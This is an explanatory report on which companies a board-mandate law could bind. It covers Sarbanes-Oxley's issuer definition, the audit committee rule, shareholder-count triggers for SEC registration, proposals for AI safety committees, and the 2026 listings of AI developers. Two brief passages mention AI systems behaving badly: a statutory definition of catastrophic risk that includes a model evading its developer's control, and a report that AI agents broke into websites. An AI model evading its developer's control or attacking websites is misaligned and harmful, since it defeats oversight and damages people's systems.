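# Which companies a law on boards can bind: public issuers and private frontier AI developers

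## Background: board mandates, public companies and frontier AI developers

A board mandate is a legal rule that requires a company's board of directors to have a certain composition, committee or power. The best-known American example is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act put the audit of listed companies' accounts under a committee of independent directors. Legal scholars have since proposed a similar committee on safety for frontier AI developers, the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies based on their dealings in the securities markets, and a law on AI safety would have to use the same test or a different one to determine which companies it covers.

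### Boards and the duty of oversight

Shareholders elect a corporation's directors, who together form its board. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and major transactions, and oversees the managers who run the business day to day. Much of the detailed work goes to committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as the accounts or executive pay, and either report back to the full board or decide on its behalf. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how investors in a young venture-backed company bargain for board seats along with their shares, so the people who oversee management are often the people who financed the company.

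American corporate law leaves most of this arrangement to the company. Delaware, where more than half of large American companies incorporate, requires a board but no particular committee. But its courts impose a duty of oversight, called the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors must try in good faith to set up a way to learn about serious risks, and must not ignore the warnings that reach them. Two of the cases in The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) concern physical safety. After a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people, shareholders sued the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go forward because the board had no committee or reporting process for food safety. In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing. No board committee was responsible for airplane safety, managers did not regularly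 report to the directors about it, and the board took no action after a fatal crash of one of the company's planes in 2018.

Blue Bell was privately held, so the duty does not depend on a stock market listing. But the duty is loose. Directors can usually meet it with any reporting system they set up in good faith, and none of them has to be independent. A court examines compliance only when shareholders sue, normally after the damage is done. The suit is derivative, meaning that shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and the company collects any award. A board mandate sets in advance who must sit on a committee and what the committee decides, and a regulator or stock exchange can check compliance before anything has gone wrong.

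### The audit committee as a model

A public company, in the everyday sense, is one whose shares anybody can buy, usually on a stock exchange. A company normally becomes public through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, for which it files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. From then on it must publish regular financial reports. A private company raises money from founders, employees, funds and other selected investors and does not take on those duties, however large it grows. Several leading AI developers went public in 2026, while OpenAI stayed private. Sarbanes-Oxley uses the more exact term "issuer", and its audit committee rule binds only listed issuers, whose securities trade on a national exchange.

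The act directed the SEC to make the exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee doesn't meet the act's requirements, and the agency did so in 2003 with *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, every member must be a director who takes no consulting or advisory fee from the company and is not an affiliate, such as someone who controls it through a large block of shares. The committee appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor, and it settles disagreements between the auditor and management. It must also give employees a way to raise accounting concerns anonymously, and it may hire its own lawyers and decide how much funding the company provides for its work. Supporters of a safety committee take the act as a model because it stopped managers, who have an interest in the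 outcome of an audit, from choosing the auditor. At an AI developer, the executives who want to launch a model may also commission its safety tests and judge whether it passed. A safety committee modeled on the audit committee would oversee the testing and have a say in whether the company releases the model.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, argues that companies across the AI industry report on their own capabilities, safety evaluations and readiness to deploy without independent verification, much as companies did with their accounts before 2002. This argument supports outside checks in general, and could equally justify a government inspectorate or a board committee.

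Fan and Nguyen, both law professors, want states to amend their corporate law to require AI startups to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. Candidates might come from a public list of willing researchers on the National Venture Capital Association's website. The committee would keep up with AI's risks through in-house and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits, and hold managers to the framework. If "independent" meant what it means in the audit committee rule, the requirement would bring new people onto many startup boards, because a general partner in a fund that controls the company counts as an affiliate and so is not independent. Fan and Nguyen do not give the committee an express power to stop a release. Carter (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and proposes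 a new class of Delaware company, the "Artificial Intelligence Corporation". It would have a separate technical oversight board, modeled on the German two-board system, and its AI systems would have to pass gates during development.

Fan and Nguyen concede that cost is one objection, since the committee rules they copy apply only to public companies, which have the resources to comply, while startups need nearly all their money to build models. But they think the danger justifies the expense. A more serious objection is that such a committee might not prevail in a real conflict. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had remained after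 his dismissal had left the board. The directors had full legal authority to remove him but could not keep him from returning. An essay in Lawfare argues that independent oversight committees do not work on their own, and recommends protection against removal and a change of incentives, modeled on independent government agencies. Audit committees have similar support, because a company that defies the rule can lose its listing. A private company has no listing to lose, so a statute for safety committees would need another sanction of comparable weight.

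### Coverage triggers and three questions

A law's coverage trigger is the fact about a company that brings it under the law. For the audit committee rule, the trigger is a listing. In Fan and Nguyen's proposal, it is being an "AI startup", but they give no test of size, spending or computing power for that term. Read literally, it would exclude Google and Meta, which train their own large models and which Fan and Nguyen class as "Big Tech", and would cover a ten-person firm with a chatbot.

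A better definition would settle which companies the law covers, but the legislature must also have the power to bind them. Fan and Nguyen address their proposal to the states. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders. Delaware could therefore require Delaware corporations to form a committee, but California might struggle to impose the same requirement on a company that has its offices in San Francisco and is incorporated in Delaware.

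Companies also change their behavior to avoid rules. A company can stay private, or buy out its public shareholders, to avoid a rule that applies only to listed companies. It can reincorporate elsewhere to avoid a state corporate law, or stop training a model just before it reaches a computing threshold.

Three separate questions apply to any trigger: whom the law names, whom the legislature has power to bind, and who can arrange to fall outside the law. For example, Congress could name every developer above a certain revenue and have ample power over American companies, but a developer might still fall below the threshold by dividing its business among several subsidiaries. Recent AI statutes guard against this by adding the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it.

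### What AI statutes require of boards

As of December 2026, California's and New York's frontier AI laws require developers to describe their governance, but not to have a board-level safety committee. The main federal bill would do the same.

Securities law contains both duties to disclose whether a company has certain committees and duties to have them, and Fan and Nguyen conflate the two. The SEC regulation they cite as the source of the committee requirements obliges a company to "state whether or not" it has standing audit, nominating and compensation committees. A company without one can comply by reporting that. The requirement to have a proper audit committee comes from the separate listing rule.

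The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duty applies to "large frontier developers", a class defined by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and revenue. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each must write, follow and publish a safety framework that "describes how" it approaches a list of matters. The list, which Morrison Foerster's *At the Frontier* sets out, includes "internal governance practices" to make sure that the company carries out the framework. A committee of independent directors would count as such a practice, but so would a vice-president with a checklist. SB 53 comes closest to involving the board in its whistleblower provisions, which require a large developer to run an anonymous reporting channel for certain employees and share the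 reports with its officers and directors every quarter. This resembles the audit committee's complaints procedure, except that SB 53 doesn't require a committee to run it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has nearly the same list as California's. It also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they describe, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that wrote a safety committee into its framework would therefore have to keep the committee or risk a suit by the attorney general. But it could remove that commitment by rewriting the framework,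 as long as it published the new text and a justification within thirty days.

The federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, whose sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the duty to describe internal governance and adds outside checks. Every year, a large developer would have to hire an auditor with no financial stake in the company, and the audit would cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the framework. The very largest developers would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess their governance and safety measures and report at least every six months. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*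 covers the rest of the bill, including a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a dangerous model, and lists no board committee.

Like Sarbanes-Oxley, the bill relies on an outside auditor, but it does not require a committee to choose the auditor. The developer must retain an auditor, and the bill does not specify who inside the company chooses one, so a chief executive could.

Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, groups it with measures in California and New York, and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, as part of a consensus on published safety frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in July 2026 that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would partly meet that objection by assessing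 adequacy, but they too would do so from outside the board.

OpenAI has a board-level Safety and Security Committee, which the company announced in 2024 could delay a model's release. Part of the legal pressure behind the committee comes from Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed OpenAI's 2025 plan to reorganise as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. According to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, the committee stays with the nonprofit parent, and on questions of safety and security the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorney general had this leverage because state attorneys general supervise charities and OpenAI grew out of one, so she does not have it over a developer that began as an ordinary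 business.

### Investor protection and harm to others

The audit committee rule protects investors. People who buy shares on an exchange rely on accounts they cannot check themselves, so it makes sense to apply the rule to listed companies and leave out companies with no public shareholders, which have far fewer investors in that position.

Harm from an AI model falls on people other than the developer's investors. SB 53's definitions, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, count a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. The definition of a frontier developer does not depend on who owns the company. The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act both exclude a fall in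 the value of equity from the damage they count, so the loss that investors suffered at Enron would not count under either. Both measures cover private and public companies, although a large private developer must disclose everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more and a large public one only holders of 50 percent or more. A safety committee rule that copied the Sarbanes-Oxley trigger would bind a developer whose shares trade on Nasdaq but not one owned by a dozen funds, even though the same model could do the same damage at either company.

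## Who counts as an issuer under Sarbanes-Oxley

Most duties in Sarbanes-Oxley fall on an "issuer". In ordinary securities law, the word covers anyone who issues a security, including a two-person startup that sells shares to a relative, but section 2(a)(7) of the act defines it more narrowly. Under the current text, in govinfo's *Public Company Accounting Reform and Corporate Responsibility*, a company is an issuer if it has securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, must file reports under section 15(d) of that act, or has filed a registration statement under the Securities Act of 1933 that has not yet taken effect and that it has not withdrawn. A company that meets none of these conditions is a private company. The definition does not depend on a company's revenue, its industry or the danger it poses to the public.

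### Registration, reporting duties and pending offerings

The 1933 act governs the sale of new securities to the public. The 1934 act, usually called the Exchange Act, governs later trading and the regular reports that companies owe to investors.

Companies come under section 12 of the Exchange Act in two main ways. Under section 12(a) (text on govinfo), brokers may not trade a security on a national exchange unless its registration there is in effect, so every company with stock on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq is an issuer. Section 12(g) requires an unlisted company to register a class of shares once enough people own them, and lets other unlisted companies register voluntarily. Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley who summarized the SEC staff's positions in 2008, notes that a company that registers voluntarily must deregister the shares before it can stop filing reports.

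Section 15(d) applies to companies that have sold securities under a registration statement but have no class registered under section 12. The usual example is a company that has sold only bonds to the public. The duty to report lasts at least through the fiscal year in which the registration statement took effect. After that, according to staff guidance from the SEC (2017), the duty lapses automatically for any fiscal year that begins with fewer than 300 holders of record. Holders of record are the people or entities named as owners in the company's register.

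The rest of the definition covers companies that are about to sell securities. A company planning an IPO normally files a registration statement on Form S-1, answers comments from the SEC's staff, and sells its shares once the SEC declares the statement effective. It becomes an issuer when it files, before the public has bought any shares. Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on personal loans to directors and executives, for example, applies from that day. If the company withdraws the statement, it stops being an issuer. Only registration statements under the 1933 act make a company an issuer on filing. A company that registers existing shares under section 12(g) files a Form 10 and becomes an issuer only when the form takes effect 60 days later.

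### Listed issuers and the audit committee rule

The audit committee rule, which section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley added to the Exchange Act as section 10A(m), binds only listed issuers. The SEC confirmed in its 2003 release that the rule does not apply to other companies that file reports. SEC staff had already said in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002), a set of answers to common questions, that section 301 did not cover companies whose shares traded on the over-the-counter bulletin board, a quotation system for unlisted stocks. A company can therefore have thousands of public shareholders and publish audited accounts every year without any independent directors on an audit committee.

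The act defines "audit committee" for every issuer. If the board has not formed one, the whole board counts as the committee. This default changes little at an unlisted issuer, because the directors do not have to be independent. At a listed issuer it would be demanding, because the SEC would then apply the independence standard to every director.

A company that lists any kind of security can fall under the rule, so one that lists only bonds would generally need an audit committee. The rule, as published in the eCFR, exempts a few groups, including foreign governments, issuers of asset-backed securities, and foreign companies whose home law gives the committee's task to a separate and independent board of auditors.

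Newly public companies get time to comply. One member of the audit committee must be independent when the registration statement takes effect, a majority after 90 days, and all of them after a year. An AI developer that went public in October 2026 could keep a representative of a controlling investor on a three-member committee until October 2027. The exchanges must give a company a chance to correct a breach before they delist it.

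### Companies with only public debt

A company that borrows from the public can become an issuer and stop being one within about a year. *In the Twilight Zone* (Nowak, Terry and Chou 2004) traces how this happens with high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because their borrowers have weaker credit. The company first sells the bonds privately to investment banks, which resell them to large institutions. Those institutions want bonds they can trade freely, so the company later offers to exchange the originals for identical registered ones. It becomes an issuer when it files the registration statement for this exchange. Once the statement takes effect, the company must file reports for that fiscal year. On the first day of the next fiscal year, the bonds invariably have fewer than 300 holders of record, so the duty lapses and the company is no longer an issuer.

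These companies usually keep filing reports anyway, because their contracts with bondholders require it. Lawyers call companies that do this "voluntary filers". In their 2002 answers, the SEC staff said that such a company was not an issuer, even though it had never sent the agency the usual notice that its duty to file was suspended. The staff reasoned that the definition covers only companies that the law requires to file.

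Some of the act's duties end at that point and others continue. Bess, Harter and colleagues (2002), writing for the law firm Gibson Dunn, list three that end:

- the chief executive and chief financial officer no longer forfeit bonuses when misconduct leads to a restatement of the accounts
- the company may again lend money to its directors and executives
- the two officers no longer have to give the certification in section 906, which carries criminal penalties.

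But the officers must still certify each report under section 302. The SEC wrote most of the act's disclosure duties into the reporting forms, as Nowak and colleagues explain, so a company that files the forms must make the disclosures, whatever its reason for filing. For instance, it must disclose whether its audit committee has a financial expert. The duty to have an independent audit committee was never in the forms, and it never binds these companies, even in the year when they are issuers, because their bonds are not listed.

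A private AI developer could therefore borrow billions of dollars for data centers without coming under the rule. If it sold bonds only to institutions and never registered them, it would not become an issuer at all. Nowak and colleagues also found that many companies had begun to sell their bonds through a holding company, partly to get around the act's ban on loans to executives. Executives in a leveraged buyout often bought stock in their company with a promissory note, which the ban prohibits at an issuer.

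### Confidential draft registration statements

A company can begin the IPO process by privately submitting a draft S-1 for the SEC staff to review. In the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012, Congress created this option for "emerging growth companies", broadly those with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. The SEC's staff opened a similar process to larger companies in 2017. Whether a company in this process is already an issuer depends on whether it has "filed" a registration statement.

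SEC staff do not treat a draft registration statement as filed. The SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) explains that an emerging growth company owes no registration fee when it submits a draft, because a confidential submission "is not a filing of a registration statement". For the same reason, submitting a draft does not lift the ban on offering securities before a company files. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) gives the same answers for larger companies and adds that nobody has to sign the draft.

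Neither set of answers mentions Sarbanes-Oxley, and staff answers are not Commission rules. But section 2(a)(7) refers to filing the same document under the same 1933 act, so it would be strange if a draft counted as filed only for that section. JD Supra's *JOBS Act Confidential Submissions*, a note for practitioners, concludes that a confidential submission does not subject an emerging growth company to Sarbanes-Oxley. On that reading, submitting a draft did not make OpenAI an issuer.

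The company becomes an issuer when it files publicly, which it must do at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings at which managers present the offering to investors. It can spend months under review as a private company and then be an issuer for only a few weeks before its shares start trading. If it drops the IPO while its draft filing is still confidential, it never becomes an issuer. A safety statute with the same trigger would probably not reach a developer until years after it had begun to train and release powerful models.

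### How shareholders can force a company to register

Section 12(g) can make a company an issuer even if it has not sought a listing or a public offering. A company must register a class of shares within 120 days of the end of its fiscal year if, on the last day of that year, it has more than $10 million in total assets and the class has at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are institutions and individuals whom the SEC considers able to look after themselves financially. An individual generally qualifies with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, not counting a home.

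Any frontier AI developer has assets far above $10 million, so the number of holders determines whether it must register under section 12(g). Holders are counted separately for each class, and shares belong to the same class only if they are similar in character and carry similar rights. Ending registration is harder than avoiding it, because a registered company can do so only when the class has fewer than 300 holders of record.

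Congress wrote section 12(g) in 1964 and, after a short transition, set the limit at 500 holders of any kind. The JOBS Act raised it to the present figures. According to a Widener Law blog post on a 2012 SEC report, about 87 percent of the companies that were reporting because of section 12(g) would not have met the new thresholds.

#### Employees

Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, and under the old limit this alone could push them toward registration. Facebook asked for relief, and in the *Response of the Office of Chief Counsel* (2008), SEC staff agreed not to object if the company did not register its employees' restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. The JOBS Act went further and removed from the count all shares that people received under an employee compensation plan, if the grants were exempt from registration under the 1933 act. In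 2016 the SEC added a safe harbor, a set of conditions that a company can meet to be sure the exclusion applies.

The exclusion depends on how the current holder got the shares. If an employee sells them to an outside investor, the buyer counts as a holder. The exclusion also applies only when a company is determining whether it must register. The statute does not extend it to a registered company trying to get below 300 holders so it can deregister.

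#### Pooled vehicles and brokers

Under eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, a corporation, partnership or trust counts as one holder however many people have money in it. The same is true of a pooled vehicle, which collects money from many investors to buy shares in a company. When a broker holds shares in its own name for its customers, an arrangement known as "street name", the broker is the only holder of record. According to SEC staff guidance, the agency first proposed counting the customers but adopted the rule without that requirement.

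Under the rule's anti-evasion clause, beneficial owners count if a company "knows or has reason to know" that investors hold shares in a particular form "primarily to circumvent" the registration requirement. Beneficial owners are the people who get the economic benefit of the shares, such as the investors in an investment vehicle.

Facebook tested this clause in January 2011, when Goldman Sachs invested $450 million in it through a single vehicle in which private investors held interests. ECJ's *The “Facebook Problem,” Secondary Market Trading and the 500 Shareholder Rule* reports that the SEC was considering whether to count the investors behind such vehicles. Because of that uncertainty, Facebook and Goldman agreed that Facebook would register by April 2012. Around the same time, Hunton, a law firm, wrote that several smaller Wall Street firms were setting up funds to buy blocks of shares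 in private companies.

The JOBS Act required the SEC to study whether it needed stronger tools to enforce the clause. The agency's staff found the existing tools adequate and recommended no legislation, according to Holland & Knight's *JOBS Act Section 504 Report* (2012). They thought the higher limit might reduce companies' motive to evade it, but said it was too early to assess the effects of the change. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that the clause works under today's thresholds. The clause is also hard to apply, because the SEC would have to show both that evasion was the main purpose of a vehicle and that the company knew or should have known this. A fund manager can usually give another reason for the vehicle, such as letting people invest sums too small for the company to accept directly.

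### A worked example

Suppose a frontier AI developer has one class of common stock and $20 billion in assets. Its shareholders are 3,000 employees who received shares under a compensation plan, 250 investment funds that own shares directly, and 12 pooled vehicles with 4,000 investors between them. If nobody has invested twice, 7,250 people and funds have a stake in the company. The employees don't count as holders of record, and each fund or vehicle counts once, so the company has 250 + 12 = 262 holders of record and does not have to register.

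Next, 2,100 accredited individuals buy shares directly from the company and still own them at the end of the fiscal year. The count rises to 262 + 2,100 = 2,362. This exceeds 2,000, so the company must register within 120 days. The table compares this with other changes from the same starting position.

| Change from the starting position | Holders of record who count | Must the company register? |
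|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | No |
| 2,100 accredited individuals buy shares directly | 2,362 | Yes |
| The same 2,100 people buy through one new vehicle | 263 | No |
| 500 individuals who are not accredited buy shares directly | 762 | Yes, under the 500-holder limit |
| The anti-evasion clause applies to the 12 vehicles | 4,250 | Yes |

If the 2,100 individuals buy through a vehicle instead of directly, only the names in the share register change. The same number of people have money in the company, and they could lose the same amount. A company that controls who may buy its shares, as most private companies do through transfer restrictions, therefore has considerable influence over whether it crosses the limit.

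A company that has to register becomes an issuer and must publish its accounts, but it does not need an independent audit committee, because its shares are not listed. The company still decides whether to list, although it has less reason to avoid an IPO once it has to publish its accounts. According to ECJ, Facebook's IPO was inevitable from the time of Goldman's investment.

### The argument for limiting duties to registered companies

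The argument for the present limit is that public investors cannot check a company's accounts and have no practical way to bargain for better information, so a company must register in exchange for access to their money. A company that has not asked the public for money has not taken on that obligation, and its investors can protect themselves. On this view, governance duties should apply only to companies that register.

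The claim about bargaining power is strongest for large funds. A venture capital firm that bargains for a board seat can also demand regular accounts, and its director may know more about the company than an independent one would. But many people with stakes in large private companies have no such power. In the example, 4,000 people own interests in investment vehicles, and they may have rights only against the vehicle's manager. The 3,000 employees may know their own part of the business well without seeing the company's full accounts. Section 12(g) counts neither group, although they are the holders least able to negotiate.

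Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, criticized the counting method in a 2021 speech. She pointed out that most shares in American markets are held in street name, so the number of holders of record has fallen sharply and is in most cases a poor indicator of how many investors a company has. She suggested that the SEC consider changing the count to match Congress's intent more closely. The SEC has not changed it. The August 2026 eCFR version of the rule, which was last amended in January 2021, still counts an entity as one holder.

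Changing only how street-name holdings are counted would make little difference to most private AI developers, because their investors tend to hold shares directly or through investment vehicles. To cover the company in the example, the SEC would have to count the investors inside each vehicle, which means changing the separate provision that treats an entity as one person.

The practical case for counting only record holders is that a company can read its own share register but may not know who has invested in a fund that owns its shares. Those investors can also change without the company's consent, so if they counted, it could cross the limit because of sales it neither approved nor heard about. According to Mondaq's *Current Developments in Securities Laws* (2012), a committee advising the SEC recommended shortly before the JOBS Act that the agency continue to count record holders. The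 committee also heard concerns that companies were distorting their pay and fundraising to stay under the old limit of 500. The practical case is weaker for a vehicle that owns shares in only one company, because the company can require a list of the vehicle's investors before consenting to the purchase.

Section 12(g) requires companies to register when their shares become widely held, even if they have never sold any to the public, so registration is not simply a condition of raising public capital. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of the Semi-Public Company* (2013) discusses companies with 2,000 beneficial owners but fewer holders of record. It mainly predicts that few small companies will want an IPO, because most institutional investors ignore a stock unless the shares in public hands are worth at least $400 million to $500 million. But it says some semi-public companies may register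 by choice, partly for a reason unrelated to raising money. Registration would bring them under the Williams Act, which regulates takeover bids and makes buyers disclose large stakes. The largest private companies can now raise sums that once required a public offering, so they can avoid registration more easily.

Other scholars reject the conclusion that governance duties should depend on investors at all. Donald Langevoort and Robert Thompson, law professors at Georgetown, argued in 2013 that the rules for public companies also respond to a demand that large and powerful businesses answer to society. If they are right, a company's size or influence would be a better test of whether it should have those duties than its number of shareholders. Defenders of the present threshold can reply that securities law is the wrong tool for making companies answer to society, since the SEC's expertise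 is in protecting investors and other agencies regulate pollution, medicines and aircraft. That is a reason to keep safety duties out of securities law, but not to exempt private companies from a separate safety statute.

### Parts of the act that apply to private companies

Some sections of Sarbanes-Oxley apply to more than issuers. Section 802 makes it a crime for anyone to destroy, alter or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. An engineer who deleted a model's test results to keep them from federal investigators could face this charge even if the developer had no public shareholders. Section 1107 makes it a crime to retaliate against a person, expressly including by interfering with their job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offense. The maximum sentence is 10 years.

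Section 806, which protects employees who report fraud, has its own coverage test. It applies to companies that have securities registered under section 12 or must report under section 15(d), but not to a company that has only filed a registration statement. It also forbids retaliation by a covered company's contractors and subcontractors. Courts disagreed about whether this protected the contractor's own employees or only those of the public company.

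The Supreme Court settled the question in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), holding by six votes to three that section 806 protects the employees of a public company's private contractors. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang had worked for private companies in the Fidelity group that advised and managed mutual funds, and said they had suffered retaliation after raising concerns about the funds. The funds were public companies under section 806, but like most mutual funds they had no employees, so any insider who noticed a fraud would probably work for a contractor. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion relied on the section's wording and on the example of Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had helped conceal its fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that this reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company. The majority did not decide how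 far the protection extends, because it considered mutual fund advisers well within any reasonable limit.

A private AI developer that supplies a listed bank or software company is a contractor in the ordinary sense, so *Lawson* may protect some of its employees. But section 806 covers only reports of SEC rule violations and certain kinds of fraud. An employee who warned that a model could help someone build a weapon would have no claim under it unless the warning also concerned, for example, false statements to shareholders. All three sections punish or compensate for particular acts, and none requires a private company to change its board.

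## Which frontier AI developers are public companies

Fan and Nguyen aimed their 2025 proposal at AI startups, which were almost all private at the time. Anthropic and xAI had no public shareholders, and OpenAI had an unusual "capped-profit" form that limited what its investors could earn. By December 2026, however, eight of the fourteen developers in the table had shares on a stock exchange, among them Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI was still private, but it had given up the capped-profit form in October 2025.

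| Developer | Legal form | Listing status | Does the US audit committee rule bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary corporation | Nasdaq, since 2004 (as Google) | Yes |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Nasdaq, since 2012 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Nasdaq, since 1986 | Yes |
| Amazon | Ordinary corporation | Nasdaq, since 1997 | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary corporation | US-listed, since June 2026 | Yes, in stages until June 2027 |
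| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors | Nasdaq, since 19 November 2026 | Yes, in stages until November 2027 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | Private (December 2026) | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ordinary corporation | Private (early 2026) | No |
| Thinking Machines | Public benefit corporation | Private (early 2026) | No |
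| Mistral | French simplified joint-stock company | Private (early 2026) | No |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company, funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer | Private (early 2026) | No |
| Moonshot | Chinese company with venture investors | Private (early 2026) | No |
| Zhipu | Chinese joint-stock company | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | No |
| MiniMax | Cayman Islands holding company | Hong Kong, since January 2026 | No |

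The five companies with an early 2026 date may have moved toward a listing since then. Mistral would first have to change its legal form, because French law does not let a simplified joint-stock company list its shares.

Zhipu and MiniMax are public companies, but they sold their shares in Hong Kong and did not register them with the SEC, so neither is an issuer under Sarbanes-Oxley. Hong Kong's exchange has its own audit committee rule. An American safety mandate that applied only to listed issuers would not cover these two companies or the six private ones.

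### The stock market listings of 2026

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and held its own IPO in June, which made xAI part of a listed issuer without a separate IPO. If SpaceX sold xAI to private investors, xAI could become private again. The SpaceX IPO raised $75 billion at the offering price. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, gives $85 billion, which probably includes sales of extra shares that the banks selling the offering had an option to buy.

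Anthropic went public by the usual route, an initial public offering. It announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, and it filed the document publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called the offering the largest in history, at $81.3 billion. That figure covers the 980 million shares first offered, at $83 each. The underwriters then exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price.

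A week after Anthropic's June announcement, OpenAI said that it had also submitted a confidential S-1 and was announcing this only because it expected the news to leak. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, the company had not decided on timing and said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". Later that month, as Ma recounts, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward going public in 2027. A main consideration was SpaceX's share price, which had jumped after its IPO and then fallen quickly.

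In an interview on 11 September, Sam Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026. Ma reports that he thought current safety concerns made it "an ill-advised moment to go public". That week a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and AI agents had broken into websites in several incidents. Altman also said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepted the safety fears as valid but wondered whether the company found it easier to talk about future catastrophe than about its present problems. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and were still waiting for a way to sell.

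Public shareholders would have little legal power to make it harder for OpenAI to put safety first. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints all of the company's directors, and the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring bar those directors from weighing shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety. An IPO would not by itself change either arrangement. But public shareholders could still make it harder to put safety first, as Altman's reasoning assumes, because a fall in the share price could put pressure on a company that pays its staff partly in shares and has to keep raising money.

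### What going public required of Anthropic

Anthropic became an issuer on 26 October, 24 days before its shares began to trade, and the ban on loans to executives has applied to it since that date. The audit committee rule began to apply when the shares were listed, and its deadlines run from 18 November, when the SEC declared the registration statement effective. A majority of the committee's members must be independent by 16 February 2027, and all of them by 18 November 2027.

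Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, from several of its board rules. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company is one. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own a company that holds a special share carrying 50.1 percent of the general vote. Nasdaq therefore does not require Anthropic to have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. Anthropic still needs an independent audit committee, because federal law requires it.

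The listing brought other duties. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the company's reports, and from its second annual report management must assess the company's controls over its accounts. Executives and directors must disclose their trades in the company's shares within two business days, a deadline that Sarbanes-Oxley introduced. The SEC's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026) for Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, shows that on 27 November he exercised options on 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold the shares for roughly $75 million. While Anthropic was private, it would not have had to publish a sale like this.

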